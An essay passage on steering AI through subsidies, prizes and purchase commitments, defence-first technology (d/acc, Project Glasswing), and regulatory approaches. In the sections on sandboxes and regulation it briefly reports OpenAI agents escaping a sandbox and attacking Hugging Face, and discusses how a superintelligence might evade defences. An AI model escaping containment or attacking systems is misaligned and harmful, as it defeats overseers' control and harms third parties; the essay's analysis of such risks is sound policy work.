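The developer chooses the automating tool because it earns 11, while the assisting tool earns 10. A subsidy just above 1 for the assisting tool reverses that choice. With the subsidy, total output is 10 lower, but by these weights society is much better off. But the weights are a moral judgement, and someone who counts every dollar equally would prefer the automating tool.

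The subsidy is small because the developer earns a share of everyone's gain, but in practice the owners pay for the tool. If the developer earned a tenth of the owners' gain, it would get 14 for the automating tool and 4 for the assisting one, so the subsidy would have to exceed 10.

If the government could redistribute money without losing any, it should let the developer automate. It could then take 92 from the owners and give it to the workers, so that owners would gain 48 and workers 62. Both groups would do better than with the assisting tool.

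But taxes discourage some work and investment, and benefits cost money to run. Workers need 90 from the owners to do as well as they would with the assisting tool, and owners would also prefer that tool if they had to give up more than 100. Redistribution therefore works better only if these losses take no more than 10 per cent of the money. This is why Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering technology is more valuable when social safety nets are less efficient.

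### When labour is worth little

Steering technology helps workers through their wages, so it can do little for them once wages are close to zero. Korinek and Stiglitz find that as technology reduces the value of labour, the benefit of steering rises at first and then falls beyond a critical threshold. Suppose a government can shift technology enough to move 5 per cent of total wages from owners to workers, and that workers value each dollar more than owners do, increasingly so as they become poorer:

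| Total wages | Amount moved to workers | Extra value of each dollar | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 60 | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

Past the threshold, the best policy relies more on redistribution. In his article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Korinek suggests a basic income that grows automatically with income from sources other than labour, or public ownership of shares in AI companies. He thinks steering AI now would give governments time to set these up. They may need that time. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn that the taxes modern states depend on could become irrelevant one after another as AI transforms the economy.

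Nobody knows how far away the threshold is. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) suggest starting to tax AI when people who work with their minds begin to consider manual jobs. Governments could watch for that in employment data, but by then many of the tools would already exist.

### Pro-worker AI

Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They divide technologies into five kinds. All five raise productivity, but only one is clearly pro-worker.

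| Kind of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper that replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Little change |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Little change |
| Automating | A robot that installs cables | Down | Down |
| New-task-creating | Fibre optics, which electricians had to learn to install | Up | Up |
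| Expertise-levelling | A device that lets a medical technician measure blood oxygen without a laboratory | Up for newcomers, possibly down for existing experts | Up or down |

In 2018, more than six in ten American workers had specialities that did not exist in 1940. But since 1980, most new work has gone to managers, professionals and technicians, and little to the factory and office workers whose jobs machines took over.

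Acemoglu and colleagues give several examples of AI that they consider at least potentially pro-worker. Schneider Electric's assistant for electricians and engineers suggests how to diagnose faults, and reportedly halves the time engineers spend on maintenance reports. A Chinese delivery platform added a tool that converts speech to text and back so that couriers with hearing impairments could talk to customers. Customers had rated these couriers lower than others, but the tool closed that gap, and their overall performance surpassed that of other couriers.

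These results concern speed and quality, and Acemoglu and colleagues have no data on how the electricians' tool affected wages. If engineers write reports in half the time, the company might give them harder problems or employ fewer of them.

They also argue that AI is better suited to assisting experts than replacing them, because it is unreliable and a tool can help an expert without always being right. This argument is weaker now than it was in February 2026, because AI has since solved major open problems in mathematics. It still holds where mistakes are serious and hard to spot, but a policy that depends on AI's weaknesses may not last long.

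### The policy levers

Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine ways for governments to encourage pro-worker AI. Three of them change what developers and employers pay or earn:

- The tax code could treat hiring and training people the same as buying equipment or software.
- Research grants could support work on how people and AI make good decisions together, since some combinations do worse than either alone.
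- Competitions could reward the best tools.

The government could also influence AI development as a customer, by concentrating on health care and education and hiring enough AI experts to know what to ask for. The US government's insurance programmes paid for about 43 per cent of the country's $4.9 trillion in health spending in 2023, and public money covers 92 per cent of spending on schools.

The remaining four change the rules of the market. Stricter competition policy would help start-ups whose plans don't depend on selling to the largest AI companies. Workers would have more say in how employers use AI, and more control over the use of their expertise as training data. Looser licensing would let people such as nurse practitioners use AI to do work now reserved for doctors. That last change is not clearly pro-worker by Acemoglu and colleagues' definition, because nurses would gain partly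 at doctors' expense.

They believe that the roughly $3 billion a year the US government spent on AI research between 2022 and 2024 is "surely enough money to move the needle". That seems doubtful for frontier models, since Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned to invest more than 150 times as much in 2026. The claim is more plausible for applications such as a classroom assistant, which a small team can build on an existing model.

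### Prizes and promised purchases

Unlike a grant, which pays researchers to try something, a prize pays only those who succeed. Its sponsor has to describe the goal precisely but doesn't have to guess who will reach it or how.

In Science|Business' *We need to invest in ‘pro-worker’ artificial intelligence research, not automation* (2024), Simon Johnson gives the example of a $1 million prize that the US defence research agency DARPA offered in 2004 for a driverless car that could cross part of the Mojave Desert. Every car failed that year. Five finished a similar course in 2005, and the leader of the winning team later started Google's driverless-car project, which became Waymo. Johnson wants similar prizes for AI that makes nurses, electricians or plumbers more productive. DARPA's prize led to cars that replace drivers, so a pro-worker prize would need a different test. Judges could test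 trained workers using the tool, measuring how well they perform and how many new problems they can solve, instead of testing the tool alone.

Prizes can work without much money. In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2012), Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas studied a century of competitions for farm machinery in England. The prizes attracted many more entrants and seem to have improved patent quality, and medals mattered more than cash.

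Governments can influence what gets invented by being a customer for it. In the early 1960s the US government bought nearly all the integrated circuits that American firms made, for missiles and spacecraft, while they were still too expensive for almost anyone else. Acemoglu (2023), in *Technology and inequality in the past and the future*, counts such purchases as one reason technology created so much new work after the Second World War. But governments can also buy things that harm people. Johnson notes that demand from local governments in China led AI start-ups there to focus on facial recognition.

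A buyer also tends to get exactly what it pays for. After a 2009 law rewarded US hospitals for using electronic health records, the share that had them rose from about 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent within a decade, but many doctors complain that the systems added hours of typing to their work. A government that paid for AI in hospitals would have to reward better care or better jobs, not just adoption.

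In an advance purchase commitment, a buyer promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, or that nobody makes in sufficient quantities, if it meets a stated standard. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers received $7 a dose for an initial quantity and agreed to supply the rest for no more than $3.50. In *Advance Market Commitments* (2020), Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder report that poor countries adopted the pneumococcal vaccine considerably faster than a rotavirus vaccine that had no such commitment. But companies had nearly finished developing the pneumococcal vaccines, so the case mostly shows that a commitment can get factories built.

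AI companies don't need that kind of help because they can copy software almost for free, but they may lack a sure customer. School districts could, for example, jointly promise to pay $30 a pupil for two million pupils if a tool raised results when teachers used it in a randomised trial. The winner would receive $60 million, and the schools would pay nothing if every tool failed.

### Fuel prices and clean-car patents

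The car industry provides some of the best evidence that incentives change what people invent. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), Philippe Aghion and colleagues counted the patents of about 3,400 firms and individual inventors. They classified patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and those for internal-combustion engines as dirty.

Fuel prices differ between countries, largely because of taxes, and each car maker sells in a different mix of countries. Aghion and colleagues estimated where each firm sold cars from where it had patented in the past, and calculated the average fuel price its customers paid. They then tested whether a firm changed what it invented when its customers' fuel prices changed, which separates the effect of prices from worldwide trends in technology.

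A 10 per cent higher fuel price led to about 10 per cent more clean patents and about 6 per cent fewer dirty ones. Firms that had mostly worked on dirty technology tended to continue with it. Even so, a simulation suggested that a carbon tax that raised fuel prices by 40 per cent would have let clean technology overtake dirty technology in about 15 years.

Market size has a similar influence on medicine. In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Acemoglu and Joshua Linn used the ageing of the US population to predict demand for different types of drug. When the potential market for a type grew by 1 per cent, the number of new non-generic drugs of that type rose by about 4 per cent.

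*Automating Labor*, a working paper by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, found that machinery makers filed 2 to 5 per cent more automation patents when low-skilled workers' wages rose by 1 per cent in the countries where they sold their products. Cheaper labour should therefore discourage automation, which supports cutting taxes on hiring. But a higher minimum wage may also encourage inventors to replace the workers it is meant to help. Similarly, Acemoglu thinks minimum wages and collective bargaining helped workers in the decades after the war only because technology was also creating new tasks.

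### Whether general-purpose AI would respond

These studies are good evidence that inventors respond to financial incentives, but such incentives can redirect car research more easily than AI research. An electric motor and a petrol engine are different machines, and an engineer who improves one does little for the other. The same AI model can assist an accountant or replace one, so a subsidy for AI that assists accountants may pay for improvements that also make it better at replacing them.

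Incentives are therefore more likely to influence the applications that developers build on top of a model than the model itself. They might also influence training. A company that expected large orders for tools that assist nurses would have a reason to train its models to explain their reasoning and ask for a nurse's judgement. But a company that expects AGI to do most jobs within a few years may think those orders are too small to matter.

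Customers have already influenced AI's direction in at least one case. Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied Chinese facial-recognition firms that won government contracts. Firms whose contracts gave them access to more surveillance data later produced more software for both commercial customers and the government. The data was probably as valuable to them as the money. A government that wanted better AI for hospitals or schools could also offer contracts that include access to data, if it could protect patients' and pupils' privacy.

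### Telling an assisting tool from a replacement

Critics object that officials can't know in advance whether an invention will help workers or replace them. Korinek concedes much of this in *Designing Policy to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, where he writes that an innovation's effects are hard to judge because people cannot know what it is before someone invents it. He would subsidise only inventions that definitely raise wages.

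Experts can disagree about a technology even after seeing it in use. In the same memo, Korinek gives Uber and Lyft as examples of innovations that increase demand for labour. Acemoglu and colleagues decline to call ride-hailing pro-worker, because it made taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets worthless and lowered their pay. Both descriptions are accurate, since many more people found work as drivers but the existing drivers earned less. An official would have to decide which group mattered more.

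The effect also depends on how an employer uses a tool. Acemoglu and colleagues compare an AI assistant that guides cleaners with disabilities through their work with the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the technology is much the same and that the employers' aims differ. A subsidy for the developer can't control those aims. An assistant may also record how experts solve problems, giving a company the data it would need to replace them.

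Korinek and Stiglitz reply that people do have a sense of who will gain and lose from much innovation, and that inventors may know when officials don't. A government could also promise to tax or reward inventions once their effects are clear. For example, it could pay developers a bonus if, after three years, wages had risen more at firms that bought their tools than at similar firms. That would avoid most of the guesswork, but start-ups often need money sooner, and developers might sell mainly to firms that were already planning to raise pay.

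Acemoglu and colleagues agree that it is hard to target work that complements people "in the abstract". They would start with particular sectors, above all health care and education, where governments already pay many of the bills and most of the work requires human judgement. Officials would then only have to test, in a trial, whether a tool helps nurses treat patients better. This is a good answer for those sectors, but it leaves out most people in offices, shops and factories, where the government buys little.

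Cutting taxes on hiring would reach those workers without requiring anyone to classify inventions. It would be expensive, because governments get much of their revenue from taxes on labour and the cut would also apply to jobs that employers were never going to automate.

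## Building protective technology first

Taxes, prizes and purchase commitments can affect both what people invent and when. Someone who expects a dangerous technology to arrive eventually can therefore use these tools to try to have protection against it ready first.

### Differential technological development

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that a ban on a commercially valuable technology will almost always be violated somewhere, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. Some violations are tolerable when the ban covers chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single one could be fatal if the technology is a weapon that copies itself. Funders and governments can, however, influence how fast different technologies advance, and so which comes first. Bostrom used the term "differential technological development" for slowing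 dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. In biology, for example, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors to come before new weapons.

Under this principle, people only have to delay an invention until the protection against it is ready, so even an imperfect delay can be useful.

Sandbrink and colleagues, in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into advice for governments and other funders. They point out that efforts at responsible innovation mostly deal with one technology at a time and overlook how technologies change each other's risks. Their main precedent is low-emission energy. Much of what governments have done against climate change is to help solar and wind power, which are lower-risk substitutes, replace coal. Funders can also back defences, such as vaccines, or safety features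 that make the risky technology itself less dangerous.

The principle works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and change when it is developed. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible. Collingridge would have doubted that people can foresee a technology's effects, but a funder needs little foresight to see that better air filters will help in a pandemic.

### Closing a six-month gap

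Suppose a dangerous capability will arrive in month 24 and the defence against it in month 30. There are several ways to change that.

| Action | Attackers get the capability | Defence is in use | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 30 | 6 |
| Delay the capability by six months | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Speed up the defence by six months | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Delay an AI model that defenders need too | 30 | 36 | 6 |
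| Give defenders that model in month 24 and everyone else in month 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Delaying the capability reduces risk as much as speeding up the defence by the same amount, but a delay needs the agreement of everyone who could build the capability. If each exposed month carries a 2 per cent chance of disaster, six exposed months carry a risk of about 11 per cent. Suppose four companies promise to wait, and each has an 80 per cent chance of keeping its word. The chance that all four do is only 41 per cent, so their promise cuts the risk to about 7 per cent. Speeding up the defence by three months, which needs nobody's permission, cuts it to about 6 per cent.

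A delay is better when nobody knows how to build the defence, since money can't reliably make someone think of it sooner. A delay also gives people time to notice dangers they had missed, but it postpones any good the technology would do.

### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder whose cryptocurrency made the Future of Life Institute rich, published his own version of the idea, called d/acc, in 2023. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes him complaining that both accelerationists and their opponents have too many plans to give a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hope for the best.

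Buterin therefore adds a condition to Bostrom's principle. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls for technologies that favour defence over attack without handing more power to central authorities. He thinks the two aims support each other because small communities can govern themselves where defence is easy, as in the mountains of Switzerland. He expects that where defence is hard, people will fight until the strongest rules.

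Buterin applies this to four fields:

- Biological defence covers air filtering, ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne germs, early detection and faster vaccines.
- Cyber defence includes secure chips, sandboxes and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires.
- Physical defence is about surviving war and disaster, for instance with local supplies of power and food.
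- Information defence helps people judge what is true. His favourite example is Community Notes, the system on X that publishes a correction only if users who normally disagree both rate it as helpful.

An air filter protects everyone in a room without anyone having to decide who is dangerous. Buterin would count a surveillance state as a failure, even though it might stop some of the same attacks.

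### The balance of attack and defence

Whether a new technology favours attackers or defenders depends on the resources needed to attack something compared with protecting it. In software, an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them. But the defender can search the code before releasing it, and one fix protects everybody who installs it.

Better tools can help attackers at first and defenders later, as Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). A simple version of their point uses a program with 100 flaws. If attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability *p*, independently, and defenders fix a share *f* of what they find, attackers end up with

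100 × *p* × (1 − *f* × *p*)

flaws that they know about and can still use.

| Chance of finding a flaw | Usable flaws if defenders fix everything they find | Usable flaws if they fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

Very good tools leave attackers with almost nothing if defenders fix everything, but better tools keep helping attackers if defenders fix only half. The largest attempt so far to put defenders first depended on how much defenders fixed.

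### Project Glasswing

In early 2026 Anthropic discovered that its new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. On 7 April it announced that it would not release the model to the public. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), it instead gave the model to a chosen group so that they could repair their software before others had a similar tool. The last row of the timing table above shows this case.

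The named partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. It also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to take complete control of a machine. Maintainers have patched all of these flaws, and the patches were among the earliest repairs.

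Most organisations had to wait for access. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) described the scheme as limited to a few major technology companies. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including energy, water and health care providers, according to Techzine. In October Anthropic opened three levels of access to security teams that pass its checks. A hospital or small business without such a team still depends on others to write patches and on its own staff to install them.

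The head start fits the "defensive" part of d/acc, but Anthropic alone decided who got it, which does not fit the "decentralised" part. The company itself suggested that an independent body might eventually be better placed to run the work. That would be an improvement, because Anthropic's partners are also its customers and, in several cases, its competitors.

### What defenders fixed

Partners working on their own code seem to have done well. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws within a month. By October, Anthropic said that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities from April to July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands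 Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic has not said how many of those the partners fixed.

Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain and almost everyone uses, did much worse. These were Anthropic's figures for serious flaws after it had scanned more than 1,000 projects:

| Stage by 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The model rated as serious | 6,202 |
| People had checked | 1,752 |
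| People had confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Maintainers had received, including some unchecked | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched | 75 |

Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. It was still early, since maintainers normally get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw, but the later figures are hardly better. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger on 2 November and counted 37,966 findings, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. Since early September, the ledger had gained almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

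The count of 217 is probably too low. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it has some interest in deflating a competitor's claims, and the ledger leaves out fixes that partners made to their own code, including 271 by Mozilla. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity also found that Anthropic's records disagreed in September, when its dashboard showed 421 fixes and its ledger showed 202 (Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Even if the true number is several times higher than 217, defenders have fixed only a small fraction of what the model found in open-source code.

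Many of the findings are also less alarming than they sound. Garrity reports that, of the flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude called 91.5 per cent serious and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. VulnCheck adds that attackers have used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it can trace to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. It could equally be a sign that early warning works, since attackers have most reason to use flaws that nobody has reported.

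### Epoch AI's review of the evidence

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from building an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, and placed Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Britain's AI Security Institute also found a large improvement in simulated multi-step attacks (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*).

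The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. 21 notable organisations recorded serious flaws at a rate 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But the organisations were searching much harder, with up to $100 million of free computing, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw that earlier AI scanners had missed. Epoch concluded that the model's practical advantage for defenders was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at picking out the flaws that mattered.

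The security expert Bruce Schneier was harsher. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, a post on his blog Schneier on Security, he called the project "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Epoch's review supports part of his complaint, but not his claim that Mythos was no better than other models.

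If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend in April, as the review suggests, other developers would have been expected to reach its level around November. Anthropic's ledger then still listed over 37,000 findings and only a couple of hundred fixes. Glasswing had given defenders extra time, but open-source maintainers didn't have enough people to make use of it.

### From finding to fixing

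Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidate flaws. The new service therefore sends reports straight to maintainers who ask for them. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in a test of 97 serious findings, 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was wrong. The maintainers of curl had a worse experience, rejecting 19 of the 34 reports they have published. The service is meant for teams that can already keep up with serious reports, so it does little for the overstretched projects that most need help.

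Paying people to write patches would probably do more. Anthropic says that companies using another of its tools on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Those companies had staff whose job was to fix the code, so they didn't have to persuade volunteers to do it.

OpenAI runs a comparable programme called Daybreak. Outside the AI companies, the start-up investor Entrepreneur First has a programme for founders of defensive technology companies and advertised it through the podcast 80,000 Hours. Buterin has paid for vaccine and indoor-air projects through his fund Balvi. The OpenAI Foundation and Coefficient Giving also support biological defence.

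Some of these fields have measured results, though they are narrower than what people hope the technology will achieve. Eadie and colleagues (2022) released bacteria continuously into a room-sized chamber and found that ultraviolet lamps of a type considered safe around people cut the amount in the air by over 98 per cent. The experiment didn't measure how many infections the lamps would prevent in an office. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) found that once a Community Note appeared on a misleading post, people reposted it about half as often. The effect over the whole life of a post was much smaller because notes tend to appear hours after the post does.

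### Tools that serve attackers too

A tool for finding security flaws can also be used to break into systems. Anthropic acknowledges this in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and relies on controlling access. The Hacker News reports that in a test of 50 simulated attack tasks, Anthropic's safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users of one Claude model and 46 for users with defensive access. They blocked none for users approved to attack systems with the owner's permission, and the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards.

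A company can separate much defensive work from attack, but at the higher levels that separation depends on whether it has vetted the right people. It also can't control models that others release. Patches carry a risk too, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, then target anyone who hasn't updated.

Some tools, such as air filters and vaccines, are useful almost exclusively for defence. A funder worried about dual use can start with these, though they don't protect against hacking.

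### Safety work that speeds up AI

Protective work can also hasten the danger, as the dispute over human feedback and ChatGPT showed. Glasswing has the same problem. Anthropic says the model's hacking skill comes from its general strength in coding and reasoning, so the company had to build a model more capable than existing ones before it could offer this defence. Partners also pay to keep using the model once their free credits run out.

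Protective work should be judged by how far it brings a defence forward relative to the danger. Work that brings the defence forward by four months and the danger forward by one still leaves people three months better off. If it brings both forward by four, the gap between them stays the same and everyone has less time to prepare for anything else. By that test, paying people to patch old software is an easy choice, but training a stronger model to find more flaws is doubtful as long as maintainers can't fix the ones they already know about. Anthropic could answer with its founders' argument that someone else would have built the model anyway.

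### Defending against a smarter system

Buterin responds to the objection that a superintelligent AI might find a way around any defence people could build by looking at the routes it would have to take. Bitcoinist quotes him naming three: hacking computers, creating a plague, and persuading people to distrust each other. If defenders made each route much harder, a hostile system would have fewer options and people would have longer to respond.

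Formal verification best supports this view, since no amount of intelligence can make a correct proof false. But a proof covers only what is in the specification, and an intruder can still deceive an employee or exploit the hardware. Sandboxes, another of Buterin's cyber defences, already have a poor record. OpenAI's agents escaped from one in July before attacking Hugging Face. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that a superintelligence may find a route that nobody has thought to guard. Defensive technology therefore looks most useful against human attackers and AI systems of roughly human ability.

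Buterin accepts that the defences may not be ready in time and proposes fallbacks. According to Coinlive, he would start with legal liability for AI users, the companies that supply them and the developers. He has also suggested extending liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over, which would give every company a reason to secure its machines.

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would have governments prepare a temporary "soft pause" that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would contain a component that stops them working unless three international bodies all sign an approval every week. Each approval would apply to every chip in the world, so the bodies couldn't shut down just one country or company. That removes the most obvious way to abuse the system, but it still gives the three bodies the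 kind of central power that Buterin designed d/acc to avoid.

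## When persuasion and incentives are enough, and when compulsion is defended

Buterin would prepare for a worldwide pause but impose it only if liability proved too weak. Others who want to steer AI would turn to compulsion much sooner, or not at all. They disagree mainly about which mistakes AI developers are likely to make and whether anyone could correct those mistakes afterwards.

### Four positions

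In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for resilience and institutional reform. They consider AI transformative, but expect its effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what the models can do. For example, AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials will still take years unless drug testing is reformed. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want many kinds of defence besides alignment, and call resilience the most neglected.

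Part of their evidence is that AI agents are much worse at open-ended work than at tasks with checkable answers. They had frontier agents write research papers, which expert reviewers rejected. They plan to repeat the test, and the result could change with the next models. A more serious problem is that slow institutions delay an AI model's benefits more reliably than its harms, since hospitals need approval to use a new tool and criminals don't.

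Opponents of regulation argue first that officials know too little. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could collect the local knowledge scattered among millions of people, whereas prices let those people act on it. A software firm will often know better than a regulator how an AI tool could go wrong in its own offices. Competing developers can also try different safeguards, while a regulator's mistake affects all of them. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. Sacks makes the same charge against Amodei's proposed law. R Street, a free-market think tank, adds that all software has flaws that need patching, and objects to giving the government a kill switch for AI companies whenever someone finds a flaw.

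These are good reasons to distrust detailed rules, but they don't address harm to outsiders, which prices mostly don't reflect. Hayek accepted this in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), where he wrote that problems such as factory smoke need some substitute for the price mechanism.

Supporters of binding tests want a law that applies mainly to the largest developers. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said it focuses on "only the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). If most of the danger comes from about five companies, a narrow law can reduce that danger while leaving thousands of others alone. It would also bind a company when competition most tempts it to skip a test. But a US law can't easily reach foreign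 developers, such as the Chinese company behind Kimi K3.

Supporters of a ban, such as Yudkowsky and Soares and the signers of the Superintelligence Statement, fear a failure that nobody could learn from afterwards. Suppose each new generation of models had a 1 per cent chance of causing an irreversible disaster. A regulator might accept that risk each time, but over 20 generations it would add up to 18 per cent. If the chance were one in a million, the total would be 0.002 per cent, and the harms of a ban would probably far outweigh its benefits. Experts' estimates of the chance per generation differ by several orders of magnitude, and nobody can safely test which is right.

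### Visible, reversible and borne by the developer

Persuasion and incentives should be enough when a developer's mistakes are visible, reversible and harmful mainly to the developer. Customers and reporters can react to a mistake they can see, and if it is reversible, they don't have to react quickly. A developer that suffers most of the harm also has a reason to prevent the mistake before anyone complains.

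| Mistake | Visible? | Reversible? | Who bears the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes its developer's own files | Quickly | Yes, from a backup | The developer |
| Hiring software rejects people unfairly | Only if someone compares many decisions | Partly | Applicants |
| A chatbot encourages a user's delusions | Sometimes, from the user's messages | Not if the user dies | Users and their families |
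| A model helps criminals break into a hospital's computers | Usually, but perhaps months later | Mostly, at high cost | The hospital and its patients |
| A company publishes the weights of a model that can help make a biological weapon | Perhaps only after an attack | No | The public |
| Developers lose control of a superintelligence | Perhaps too late | No | Everyone |

Only the first mistake clearly meets all three conditions. When just one condition fails, a limited law can often help. For example, a government can require independent audits of hiring software to reveal unfairness, or make developers liable for harm to other people. Such laws use compulsion, but they don't require the government to decide which AI systems anyone may build.

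Audits and lawsuits cannot undo an irreversible harm, so people have to prevent it or make it less severe. The best case for Kapoor and colleagues' position is that resilience can make such harms less severe. Backups make it easier to recover from a cyberattack, and clean air and fast vaccines could make a potentially catastrophic outbreak smaller.

Losing control of a superintelligence would harm its developers too, but that may not be enough to make them careful. A founder who takes the risk could gain enormous wealth and power, while billions of people would share the danger without having agreed to it. Founders may also be unusually confident that they will succeed.

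Risks can also change category as models improve. The July attack by OpenAI's agents was visible partly because Hugging Face published its own report, five days before OpenAI did. More capable agents might leave fewer traces for a victim to find.

### The vulnerable world argument

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom examines the worst case by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial technologies) or grey (mixed ones). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back.

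"By default" refers to the world as it is now, where governments can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and a few people among billions would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. Humanity was lucky that nuclear weapons need materials that are hard to get. Bostrom argues that if people could have made them at home, cities could not have survived without far stronger policing.

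Persuasion would fail if enough people could each cause a catastrophe. Suppose a million people could, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year would be 63 per cent. If campaigners persuaded half of those people never to do it, the chance would still be 39 per cent. If police instead stopped 99 per cent of all attempts, the chance would fall to about 1 per cent a year, but it would still be 63 per cent over a century.

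Bostrom therefore considers extreme measures, such as making everybody wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones while officials check whatever software flags as suspicious. He doesn't recommend building this now, and he acknowledges that a tyrant could use it to stay in power. That is a strong objection, because a tyranny that watches everyone might be permanent too. Nobody knows, either, whether there is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

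For frontier AI, the argument supports much less surveillance than the freedom tag would involve. As long as training the most dangerous models takes huge data centres, inspectors can watch the data centres instead of people. But if a company publishes the weights of a model that can help almost anyone make a weapon, inspectors can no longer rely on watching data centres. The argument therefore most strongly supports controlling the release of such weights.

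### Responsive regulation

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a pyramid of enforcement, in which regulators try persuasion before punishment. The regulator starts at the base by explaining the problem and asking the company to fix it. If the company refuses, the regulator issues a warning, then a fine, then perhaps a criminal charge, and can finally suspend or revoke the company's licence. The regulator returns to gentler measures once the company cooperates.

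The theory is that most companies will cooperate when a regulator starts with persuasion, because they know penalties can follow. Starting with punishment makes willing companies defensive, but the regulator still needs penalties for companies that ignore persuasion.

The chemical industry tried self-regulation with little enforcement. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in 1984, US manufacturers adopted a code called Responsible Care. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that members reduced their pollution no faster than other firms, and possibly more slowly. A later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that members' plants had about 16 per cent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than they would have had outside the programme.

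US nuclear operators did better. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors visit each plant and compare it with the others. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes how managers at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania resisted the institute's criticism for years. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then took its complaints to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. The institute had already identified the problems, but it needed the commission's power to get the company to act.

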